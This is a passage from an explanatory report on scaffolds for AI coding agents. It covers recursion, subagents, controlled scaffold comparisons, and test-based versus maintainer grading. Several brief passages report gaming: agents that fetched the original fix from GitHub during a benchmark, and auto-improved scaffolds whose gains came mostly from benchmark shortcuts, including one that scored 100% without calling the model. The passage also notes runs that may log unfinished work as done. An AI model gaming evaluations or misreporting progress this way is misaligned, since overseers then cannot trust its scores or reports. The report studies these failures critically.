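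A scaffold can discard the conversation and start afresh from notes instead of compressing it repeatedly. The first run writes a progress file that lists the parts of the job, what is done, what failed and what comes next. Each later run starts with an empty context, reads the file and the code, completes one part, runs the tests, updates the file and ends. This avoids making summaries of summaries, and a person can read the file and correct it. But if one run records a feature as finished when it isn't, later runs will build on the error, so the scaffold should make every new run repeat the tests before relying on the file.

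One experiment suggests that most of the value is in the saved code, and that such notes become useful once there are decisions and rejected ideas to remember. Chen and colleagues restarted coding runs from the partly finished code, without the earlier history. At the three-quarter point, the agent finished 71.9% of the tasks without a summary and 86.1% with one. It finished only 15.6% when it restarted from the original code, presumably because too few steps remained. At the one-quarter point, the summary didn't help at all. These runs averaged 19 rounds, so they are weak evidence about a project that takes days.

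Direct evidence for storing notes in files is limited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates the evidence as only "directional", citing a company's engineering blog and an interview. It lists two 2026 experiments on a related practice, keeping a file of standing instructions in a code repository, as null or conflicting results. These experiments were by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Khatri. As an example of how such files become inaccurate over time, it describes one that gave three different counts of the same library's contents.

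### Subagents working in parallel

An agent can also save space by giving part of the job to a subagent. The subagent might read 40 files to find where a program checks passwords, then return only a two-line answer to the main agent. Claude Code uses subagents this way to search code and plan next steps. If parts of the job are independent, several subagents can work on them at once, and the job takes as long as the slowest subagent.

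A subagent knows only what its instructions contain. If the main agent leaves out the requirement that the program still run on an old version of a database, the subagent may write code that doesn't. Parallel subagents can also make incompatible decisions. For example, one might rename a function while another writes code that calls it by the old name, and each passes its own tests. Somebody has to combine the pieces and test them together, which takes more work the more the pieces depend on each other. Searching, reading and reviewing are therefore easier to divide among subagents than a change that affects the entire program.

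### Recursion

Recursion means solving a problem by applying the same procedure to smaller parts of it. An agent is recursive if its subagents can start subagents of their own, or if a model calls itself on pieces of its input. In outline:

```
solve(question, text, depth):
    if depth = 0 or text is short:
        return model(question, text)
    answers = []
    for part in split(text):
        add solve(question, part, depth - 1) to answers
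    return model(question, answers)
```

With a depth of 1, the first model divides the text and ordinary model calls process the parts. With a depth of 2, those calls can divide the parts again. Each call has its own context and returns only its answer to the call that started it. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares this to a stack of pages where the running model sees only the top page. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already let one programming session start another for a subtask.

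*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) presents a general method for handling inputs too long for a model to read. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting the whole text in the model's context window. It gives the model only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and that code can call a language model on any part. The results go into further variables, and the model sees only a shortened version of what its code prints. The run ends when the model puts its answer in a variable called Final.

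The model therefore writes its own code for the splitting in the outline above, and does so differently for each question. Because the calls are inside code, a short loop can launch thousands of them, whereas an agent that has to write each request to a subagent separately could manage only a few.

The main experiment used four kinds of task. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a code repository. BrowseComp-Plus requires the model to piece together an answer from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list by meaning and then count or compare the classes. OOLONG-Pairs needs almost every pair of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. GPT-5 ran the session and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls. All scores are out of 100:

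| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursion, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursion, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
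| Recursion, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

An ordinary coding agent did about as well as this method on the first two tasks once the researchers put the input in a file. Most of the method's large gain over GPT-5 alone on those tasks therefore comes from keeping the text out of the context window and searching it with code. Recursion makes a large difference on the two OOLONG tasks, where the model has to judge nearly every entry. Allowing calls to other models raises the OOLONG score from 36.0 to 56.0, though GPT-5 alone scored 44.0 and deeper recursion adds little. On OOLONG-Pairs, the score rises with every level of depth, but that benchmark has only 20 questions.

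Two of the paper's headline comparisons are also less controlled than they appear. The abstract reports a median advantage of 26% over summarising, but the GPT-5 summarising agent used the much weaker GPT-5-nano for its summaries to save money. The 13% advantage over Claude Code comes from comparing GPT-5 with a different model, Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhang and colleagues report several problems. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, made thousands of calls for basic tasks until they added a warning to its prompt. It also made many more programming errors than GPT-5, and at greater depths the errors spread to the calls below, so its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Models sometimes submitted a plan as the final answer. Typical costs were modest, but a few runs were very expensive. At depth 2, an OOLONG question cost GPT-5 $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25.

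### Reruns and rivals

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, reran the method at Apple and concluded that recursion is not the main reason it works. With GPT-5, the version without calls to other models scored higher on CodeQA (65.2 to 59.5) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7 to 86.0), while the recursive version scored higher only on OOLONG (53.0 to 50.5). With Qwen3-Coder, the recursive version scored higher on all three.

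These results partly contradict the original ones, in which recursion at depth 1 helped GPT-5 on every task. The biggest discrepancy is GPT-5's OOLONG score without recursive calls, which was 36.0 in the original and 50.5 in the rerun. The OOLONG and CodeQA tests have 50 questions each, so one question is worth two points, and that is too few to establish small differences in either paper. The three-benchmark comparison also leaves out OOLONG-Pairs, where Zhang and colleagues found the clearest benefit.

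Apple's alternative makes eight attempts in parallel, keeps those that agree on the most common answer, and chooses among them by the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. With this method, which uses no recursion, GPT-5 scored 74.1 on CodeQA and 60.7 on OOLONG. Alizadeh and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of time, but eight attempts use more computing than one. Their result is better evidence for repeated attempts with a decent checker than for a kind of agent that needs less computing.

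A smaller replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), had more discouraging results. It tested recursion depths of 1 and 2 on two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, running each condition once on 20 questions. On a simple search for a number hidden in a long text, both models scored 100% without the scaffold. DeepSeek fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while its average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and then 344.5. When asked for the "magic numbers" in one text, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

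On OOLONG, Kimi K2's score dropped from 86.6% alone to 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. DeepSeek's score rose from 0% alone to 42.1% at depth 1, then fell to 33.7% at depth 2. Wang found that DeepSeek had worked out the answers when run alone but scored 0% because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so its gain is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Wang's OOLONG texts were at most about 65,000 tokens long, compared with 131,000 in the original experiment. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that recursion often did worse than the plain model on texts under 131,000 tokens. The studies suggest using recursion when the input is too long for the model to read or when nearly every entry needs its own judgment, and leaving it out when the model can simply read the text. Whether deeper recursion helps depends on how reliably the model writes code.

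The most obvious use for an agent meant to replace a software professional is reading a repository. Maintainers have an advantage over newcomers partly because they know where to look, and an agent that can query the entire repository may gain some of that advantage. It won't learn the organisation's preferences unless somebody wrote them down. None of the four original tasks involves changing a program, whose parts depend on one another much more than the entries in a list do.

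In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave each part to a full agent with files, tools and the ability to start further agents, down to a default depth of three. The main agent writes a script that launches the others, which put their results in a shared file. On 199 OOLONG questions with GPT-5, this method scored 81.36%, compared with 71.75% for a Codex-style agent and 64.38% for a recursive language model. The researchers, at the accounting firm PwC, took the two lower scores from another paper without rerunning those systems, and they didn't measure the cost. Their agents scored above 90% on most texts of up to 64,000 tokens, but only 53 to 67% on those of a million tokens or more, where recursion should help most. On some of the longer texts, the main agent answered directly without starting any subagents.

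Training may help with that, since most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to delegate. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained agents to call themselves, and they did better than single agents on all three benchmarks tested. On one benchmark, with a context of 8,000 tokens, the recursive agent solved 95% of the tasks overall and 88% of the hard ones, while the single agent solved 24% overall and none of the hard ones. Partway through training, the recursive agent briefly learned to print its entire input into its context, which filled the space that recursion was meant to save.

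## Measuring how much the scaffold adds

Each design in the previous section could plausibly help. To measure how much a design helps, an evaluator runs the same model in two scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same token budget, and compares the results task by task.

Tools are the hardest thing to keep equal because they are part of the scaffold. An evaluator testing whether a planning step helps has to give the agent the same tools with and without that step. Otherwise, a gain from a better search tool could look like a gain from the planning step. A firm choosing between two finished products can compare them as they are, though the result won't show which part caused any difference.

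The task-by-task comparison matters because the same totals can be strong or weak evidence, depending on which tasks each scaffold passed. Suppose scaffold A passes 60 of 100 tasks and scaffold B passes 55. If A passed every task that B passed and five more, all five disagreements favour A, and chance would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. If A passed ten tasks that B failed and B passed five that A failed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

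Each scaffold also needs more than one run, since an agent's results vary when it repeats the same tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified gave scores up to 6 points apart. An evaluator who runs two scaffolds once each can't tell a gain of that size from luck.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

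METR usually measures time horizons with the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. Some readers doubt its results because they expect Claude Code and Codex to do much better, given how much work has gone into them. In February 2026, METR reported testing this by remeasuring Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, after first using ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex, after first using Triframe. Each model had the same number of tokens per run in both of its scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5.

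METR used a bootstrap to compare the results. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in the suite. In the simplest version, a computer picks tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until its list is as long as the suite. Some tasks appear several times in this bootstrap sample and others not at all. The computer recalculates both time horizons from the sample, records which is longer, and repeats the process many times.

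Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, but METR found neither difference statistically significant. These percentages indicate which scaffold the data favour, but they don't measure how much better it is. A result near 50% could mean that the scaffolds are equally good or that the suite is too small to detect a real difference.

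METR also checked whether the token budget had limited the agents' performance. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising as token use approached the 8 million budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

The researcher who ran the test lists several limitations. METR's adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. The agents also worked without supervision, whereas people mostly check on the work as it goes when they use either product.

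GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for coding, might also have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did. The researcher doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large effect. METR's earlier tests offer some reassurance, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, and Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code, showed no major improvement over their results in METR's own scaffolds.

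### Two much larger gaps

Starace found gaps of up to 28 points between the same model's scores in different scaffolds. He ran five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds. He preregistered the study, publishing his predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the planner-actor-rater design and 56% with ReAct. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points.

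The largest gap is hard to interpret because the study departed from its plan. The scaffolds were supposed to share one set of tools, but ReAct kept a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus 4.7 gained about as much over ReAct with planner-then-executor as with planner-actor-rater, so most of its gap is between ReAct and scaffolds that differed from it in tools as well as design.

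A fault in Anthropic's service also made many runs fail, mostly in the two structured scaffolds. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Excluding them could also bias the comparison, because it may have removed more of the hard questions from the structured scaffolds' results than from ReAct's.

Finally, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, because its cost was unpredictable. This applied to every scaffold, but a written plan may help more when the model can't reason privately. In a small test on 45 coding tasks, Liu and Han found that the effect of switching off reasoning depended on the scaffold. One Qwen model's score fell 11 points in a minimal scaffold but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode.

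The gap is even larger on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the evaluators' standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. The evaluators then reviewed the failures by hand, accepted eight answers that the grader had wrongly rejected, and removed one impossible task. These corrections raised the score to 95%, but only the 36-point increase from 42% to 78% can be due to the scaffold.

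The same switch from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered Opus 4.1's score by almost 10 points, but raised Sonnet 4's by 14 and Sonnet 4.5's by 18. The evaluators suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. They have not tested either explanation.

### Comparing a new scaffold with a rerun

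Liu and Han ran the best-controlled scaffold comparison of late 2026. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model a single command-line tool. They also reran unchanged agents to see how much results vary by chance. In early runs with web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen downloaded the original fix from GitHub in most attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

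On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same model with the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, where scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average.

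Individual models could still do much better in one scaffold than another. On the easier tasks, a Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. On the hardest tasks, a DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Leaked tasks may hide some of the differences between scaffolds, since a model that remembers a repair from its training might produce it in any scaffold. But leaks are probably not the whole explanation, because no scaffold was consistently best with one of the DeepSeek models on spreadsheet editing and data analysis either.

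*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, had also found small differences in pass rates. Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points across scaffolds. A study this small can easily miss a real effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference four times in five.

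Vats and Golev's better-known result is that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. The true ratio is probably smaller, because Goose may have left some tokens out of its count. Vats and Golev's figures for one model imply that Goose used about 750 tokens per turn, but in Liu and Han's study, even mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool description, which it resends every turn, took 800. Vats and Golev also list differences in token accounting as a likely part of the gap. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, and under 10% more with Opus 5.5.

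Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found much larger differences in pass rates on harder work. They tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
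| Claude Code | 49.2% | not tested |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| Codex | not tested | 55.6% |

Opus 5 beats GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but loses to it by 30 points in PI. Model rankings also reversed between scaffolds in *When Agents Fail* (2026). Li and colleagues counted only one run per task and did not match the budgets, so differences of a few points in the table mean little. But Opus 5 passed 17 more tasks in OpenHands than in PI. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes here too, that would be only about eight tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

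### Why the results differ

Some of the largest gains come from replacing a scaffold that was limiting the model. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) changed only how a scaffold handled long conversations and stalled work. With a context window of about 20,000 tokens, the agent's complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169, but current models usually have far larger windows, which conversations would fill less often.

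Other gaps arise because a scaffold's default settings don't suit the way a model works. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failed action. This ended 55 runs in Li and colleagues' experiment, 48 of them because the model Kimi K3 kept requesting a file edit without including the text to write. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs were stuck until the deadline on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands, which may be one reason it does well in PI.

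A single scaffold setting, such as the time limit on commands, can decide whether an agent passes a task. On an image-editing task, Kimi K3 wrote a command that left the editing program waiting for input. The PI scaffold let the command hang until the task's 40-minute limit, and the agent failed. The openJiuwen scaffold stopped the command after five minutes and returned a timeout message. The model then identified the problem, checked the image and passed. The OpenCode deficit in Liu and Han's study may have a similar cause, since OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue a reply that reaches the length limit. With a longer limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the increase could still be due to chance.

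Training a model for one scaffold can also make it worse in others. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on logs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. It is less clear that a company's own scaffold is best for its models. Opus 5 got its highest score with Claude Code on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra did not get its highest score with Codex on any of them.

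These explanations fit most of the conflicting results. METR compared scaffolds that already worked well on tasks with generous budgets, while CORE-Agent seems to have suited Opus 4.5 badly. Starace's comparison didn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of its tools. Grading errors can also widen the gap between two scaffolds if one scaffold's style of answer triggers them more often. For example, METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. METR found these errors by looking at tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than its own scaffolds.

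### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Published scores seem to support the idea that the choice of scaffold matters less for newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects SWE-bench results from many sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while those of Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. These were not controlled comparisons, and the Opus range combines two models.

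The range is also narrower partly because scaffolds can't differ by much when every score is close to 100%. On the easier tasks in Liu and Han's study, Opus 5.5 passed 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The difference is only two points, but if it is real, Opus 5.5 fails about 40% more often in mini-SWE-agent, which would matter to a firm that has to repair every failure.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the claim with ten Qwen and DeepSeek models of different strengths. On repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle, and only 0.6 points for the strongest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

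On ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, the pattern reversed. Only the strongest models benefited consistently from OpenCode, with gains of 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues ran every model with reasoning switched off, so these gains may not apply to the models as people normally use them.

They also added individual components to mini-SWE-agent. Specialised subagents raised the two models' ProgramBench scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, and better file tools raised them by 4.6 and 3.5. General-purpose subagents and compaction each lowered both scores. The specialised subagents had instructions to study the existing program's behaviour, compare it with the new program's and review the submission, so part of the gain comes from people's prior knowledge of how to approach this kind of task.

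Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On GAIA's easier questions, the Anthropic models followed that pattern once he excluded the faulty runs. But on the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, had the largest gap. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ready-made tools helped models that were weak at using the command line, while models that were good at it did better, and more cheaply, with the command line alone.

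The claim therefore holds best for tools that compensate for a model's weaknesses, and for small repairs to an existing program. It is weakest for long, open-ended work, where perhaps only a stronger model can use the extra structure. Much of an experienced professional's work is long and open-ended, so a small scaffold effect on bug fixes is poor evidence that the scaffold won't matter for the rest of the job.

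An elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators measure and what a model could do with the best available scaffold and prompts. Starace quotes an earlier estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. He concludes that a score from a single scaffold is weak evidence of what the model itself can do. METR found no such gap for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and thinks any gap is probably small for other recent models. But METR's result covers only two capable scaffolds for each model, so it doesn't rule out a better one that nobody has tried.

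Trying many scaffolds and reporting only the highest score overstates the agent's ability, because the highest of six noisy scores is partly due to luck. Choosing the scaffold on a separate development set, as METR does, guards against this.

### Automatically improved scaffolds

An AI agent can also search for a better scaffold. It reads the logs of failed runs, edits the scaffold's prompts or code, tests the new version and keeps changes that raise the score. In Lee and colleagues' *Meta-Harness* (2026), this process produced a scaffold in which Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 74.7% in one that people had built. Lee and colleagues searched for the scaffold on the same tasks they used to score it.

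In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) checked where such gains come from. They gave the original scaffold as much computing as the improved one, and removed from the improved one any shortcuts they found that worked only on that benchmark. In 21 cases with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. One scaffold for simulated household tasks had grown into a 503-line program that scored 100% without calling the language model.

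Shortcuts explained much less of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Still, two of the improved scaffolds there did worse than the originals on new tasks, and the search found no improvement for Claude Opus 4.8.

Strong agents are harder to improve because they have more successes to lose. If the original agent passes a share *p* of tasks, and a new scaffold fixes a share *r* of its failures but breaks a share *q* of its successes, the score changes by (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*. For an agent that passes half its tasks, breaking 1% of the successes cancels out fixing 1% of the failures. For one that passes 90%, the scaffold has to fix 9% of the failures to offset breaking 1% of the successes.

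*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why improved scaffolds often fail on new benchmarks. In its test, the *Meta-Harness* method gained 12.7 points on tasks the agent had previously failed and lost 16.8 on tasks it had previously solved, a net loss of 4.1 points. The paper's own method gives advice only in particular situations, such as when the agent is about to finish. That method gained 13.0 points and lost 9.7. Across three models and two benchmarks, its net gains ranged from 1.1 to 7.9 points, averaged over three runs.

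Those gains are more convincing than most because the researchers fixed the scaffold before testing it on the new benchmarks. The method still needed many tasks to learn from. When it had 50 instead of 100, the agent scored 2.4 points lower than it did at the start. The paper's headline comparison, in which an improved DeepSeek agent beats GPT-6 Astra, is less informative because Astra ran only in basic scaffolds.

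Some evidence suggests that a scaffold improved with one model can also help another. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold developed automatically with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. The original scaffold had only a command line, and Sonnet's reasoning was turned off, so the result doesn't show that the method would improve a mature product such as Claude Code.

### Have the gains been measured against human experts?

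Only METR's comparison reports its result in human working time, and it found no clear gain. The other studies compare agents with agents. For Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks, annotators only estimated that an engineer would need more than an hour. We can't convert a three-point gain into hours of expert work without knowing how long people take on the additional tasks that a better scaffold solves.

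A direct test would compare experts with both versions of the agent, and it would count what the agents broke as well as the requests they completed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents handled a series of requests on the same repository, which is closer to a maintainer's work than a single repair. One of the four models, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke tests it was supposed to keep passing in 26% of the series when it used mini-SWE-agent. With three other scaffolds, it did so in 36 to 62% of the series.

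## Grading the work: automatic tests, expert review and cheating

Most of the scores in these scaffold comparisons come from automatic graders, which for software are usually sets of tests. Tests cost little to run and usually give the same result each time, so an evaluator can grade thousands of attempts with them. Engineers in a firm also run tests, but a colleague then reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the program. An agent that replaces an engineer has to pass this review as well.

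### What tests can judge

Suppose an agent has to add discount codes to an online shop. A test applies a 10% code to a $50 order and checks that the total is $45. This would catch a bug that takes off $10 instead of 10%, but not one that lets a customer use the same code twice, unless somebody also wrote a test for that.

Tests of the existing program catch some of the damage a change does elsewhere. If the agent altered a shared rounding function to make its totals come out right, the tests for refunds might fail. If nobody wrote tests for refunds, the mistake can go unnoticed until customers find it.

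Tests are least useful for checking the qualities that matter to the next programmer. The agent may have pasted in three copies of the code that adds up an order instead of calling the existing function. The shop works just as well, so every test passes, but when the tax rules change, somebody has to find and edit every copy. The agent may also have added an outside library that the project avoids. Other automatic tools, such as linters, which check code against style rules, catch some of these problems. A team can automate the check for any preference it can state as a precise rule, but noticing that the project already has a function for the job usually takes somebody who knows the project.

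### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026, METR reported how much difference review makes. It had four active maintainers of open-source projects review 296 patches (sets of proposed edits) that agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a tool that produces documentation) and one on pytest (a testing tool). The agents ran on five models. The oldest was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

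The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they do in real reviews, using private copies of the projects from when the problems were current. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them which patches came from agents, though they may have guessed some from the style. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly.

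Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed stray debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers not to mind missing tests, which a real project would often require. But the maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally see beside a change, and METR instead told them that the patches had passed an automatic grader.

As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. So even a patch that was good enough for the project had about a one-in-three chance of rejection in this study. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches, including most of those they rejected, as at least 80% of the way to acceptance.

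To allow for this strictness, METR divides an agent's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human patches that the projects had already merged. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, agents scored 34.9 percentage points lower under review than under the tests before the adjustment, and 24.2 points lower after it. The adjustment therefore adds 10.7 points to the average acceptance rate, so that rate must have been about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it. This puts the average test score at about 58%. METR says roughly half of the patches that pass the tests are unfit to merge, even after the adjustment, though on these averages the share is slightly over 40%.

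The control group has only 47 patches, and METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty this creates. The group's 68% acceptance rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55 to 81%. The agent with 34% of its patches accepted could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 42 to 62%, and the average gap between tests and review could be about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are now part of their projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the agents look worse by comparison.

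METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It had them review 31 such patches, for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of the problems. OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests among the SWE-bench Verified problems that models often fail, so the tests may have wrongly rejected more patches than this sample suggests. That would make the gap smaller than METR's figure. But only a large number of wrongly rejected patches could close a 24-point gap, and the gap appeared in all three projects: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so we can't tell whether pytest's gap is larger because the project has higher standards or because it had a stricter reviewer.

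### Why they rejected patches

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting patches. Some patches had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program, and some didn't properly fix the reported problem. Nearly all these patches had passed the tests, so the tests missed faults in behaviour as well as in style.

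Code quality accounts for much of the difference between models. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5's subsequent improvement was mostly in quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

Review can therefore change how models rank. METR converted both sets of grades into time horizons. Under the tests, GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes and Opus 4's was 35. Under review, GPT-5's fell to 2 minutes and Opus 4's to 4. Sonnet 4.5 had the longest horizon both times, but it fell from 50 minutes to 8. METR had to extrapolate to get these figures because SWE-bench problems don't vary much in length, so only the large overall drop is reliable.

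It is less clear whether agents are improving more slowly under review than under tests. Adjusted review scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study does little to weaken optimistic arguments based on the trend, but it is a much bigger problem for anyone who takes a test score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's problems.

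### Would feedback or newer models close the gap?

Each agent had one attempt, whereas an engineer revises the code and resubmits it when a reviewer requests changes. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. A round of feedback might fix more.

But giving feedback takes the maintainer's time. In METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, one maintainer fixed a crashing script in 5 minutes. If an agent needs 10 minutes of her attention to fix a similar bug, it saves her no time, even if she merges its second version. A better study would let both agents and people revise their work and would measure how long the reviewer spends.

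The patches were also small. The human ones changed about 17 lines on average, while those in an earlier 18-task METR exercise changed over 500. In longer changes, an agent has more chances to depart from a project's conventions, so review might lower its score further. The newest model in the study is from 2025. The gap could be much smaller for models from late 2026, or it could have persisted as their test scores rose.

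A later METR test did have an expert review work from 2026 models. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. This figure isn't comparable to the 68% of human patches that maintainers accepted in the other study, because it covers ideas rather than patches accepted for merging, and it has no human control.

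The speedrun also shows how a grader can go wrong when the score is based on measured time. Six models each started from a version that people had already made very fast. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to make it faster, but careful checking showed that their gains were random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%.

Repeated attempts easily produce false gains of this kind. Suppose the running time of an unchanged program varies with a standard deviation of 1%, and an agent tries 20 changes that have no effect on speed, timing each once. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9% faster, which is more than either real improvement. The remedy is to time the winning version several more times and ignore the original timing.

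### Work with no quick check

Much professional work is neither tested nor timed. The newsletter Understanding AI considers METR's reliance on easily verified tasks a deeper problem than its shortage of hard ones. METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes two tasks that depend on judgment, both relevant to automating AI research.

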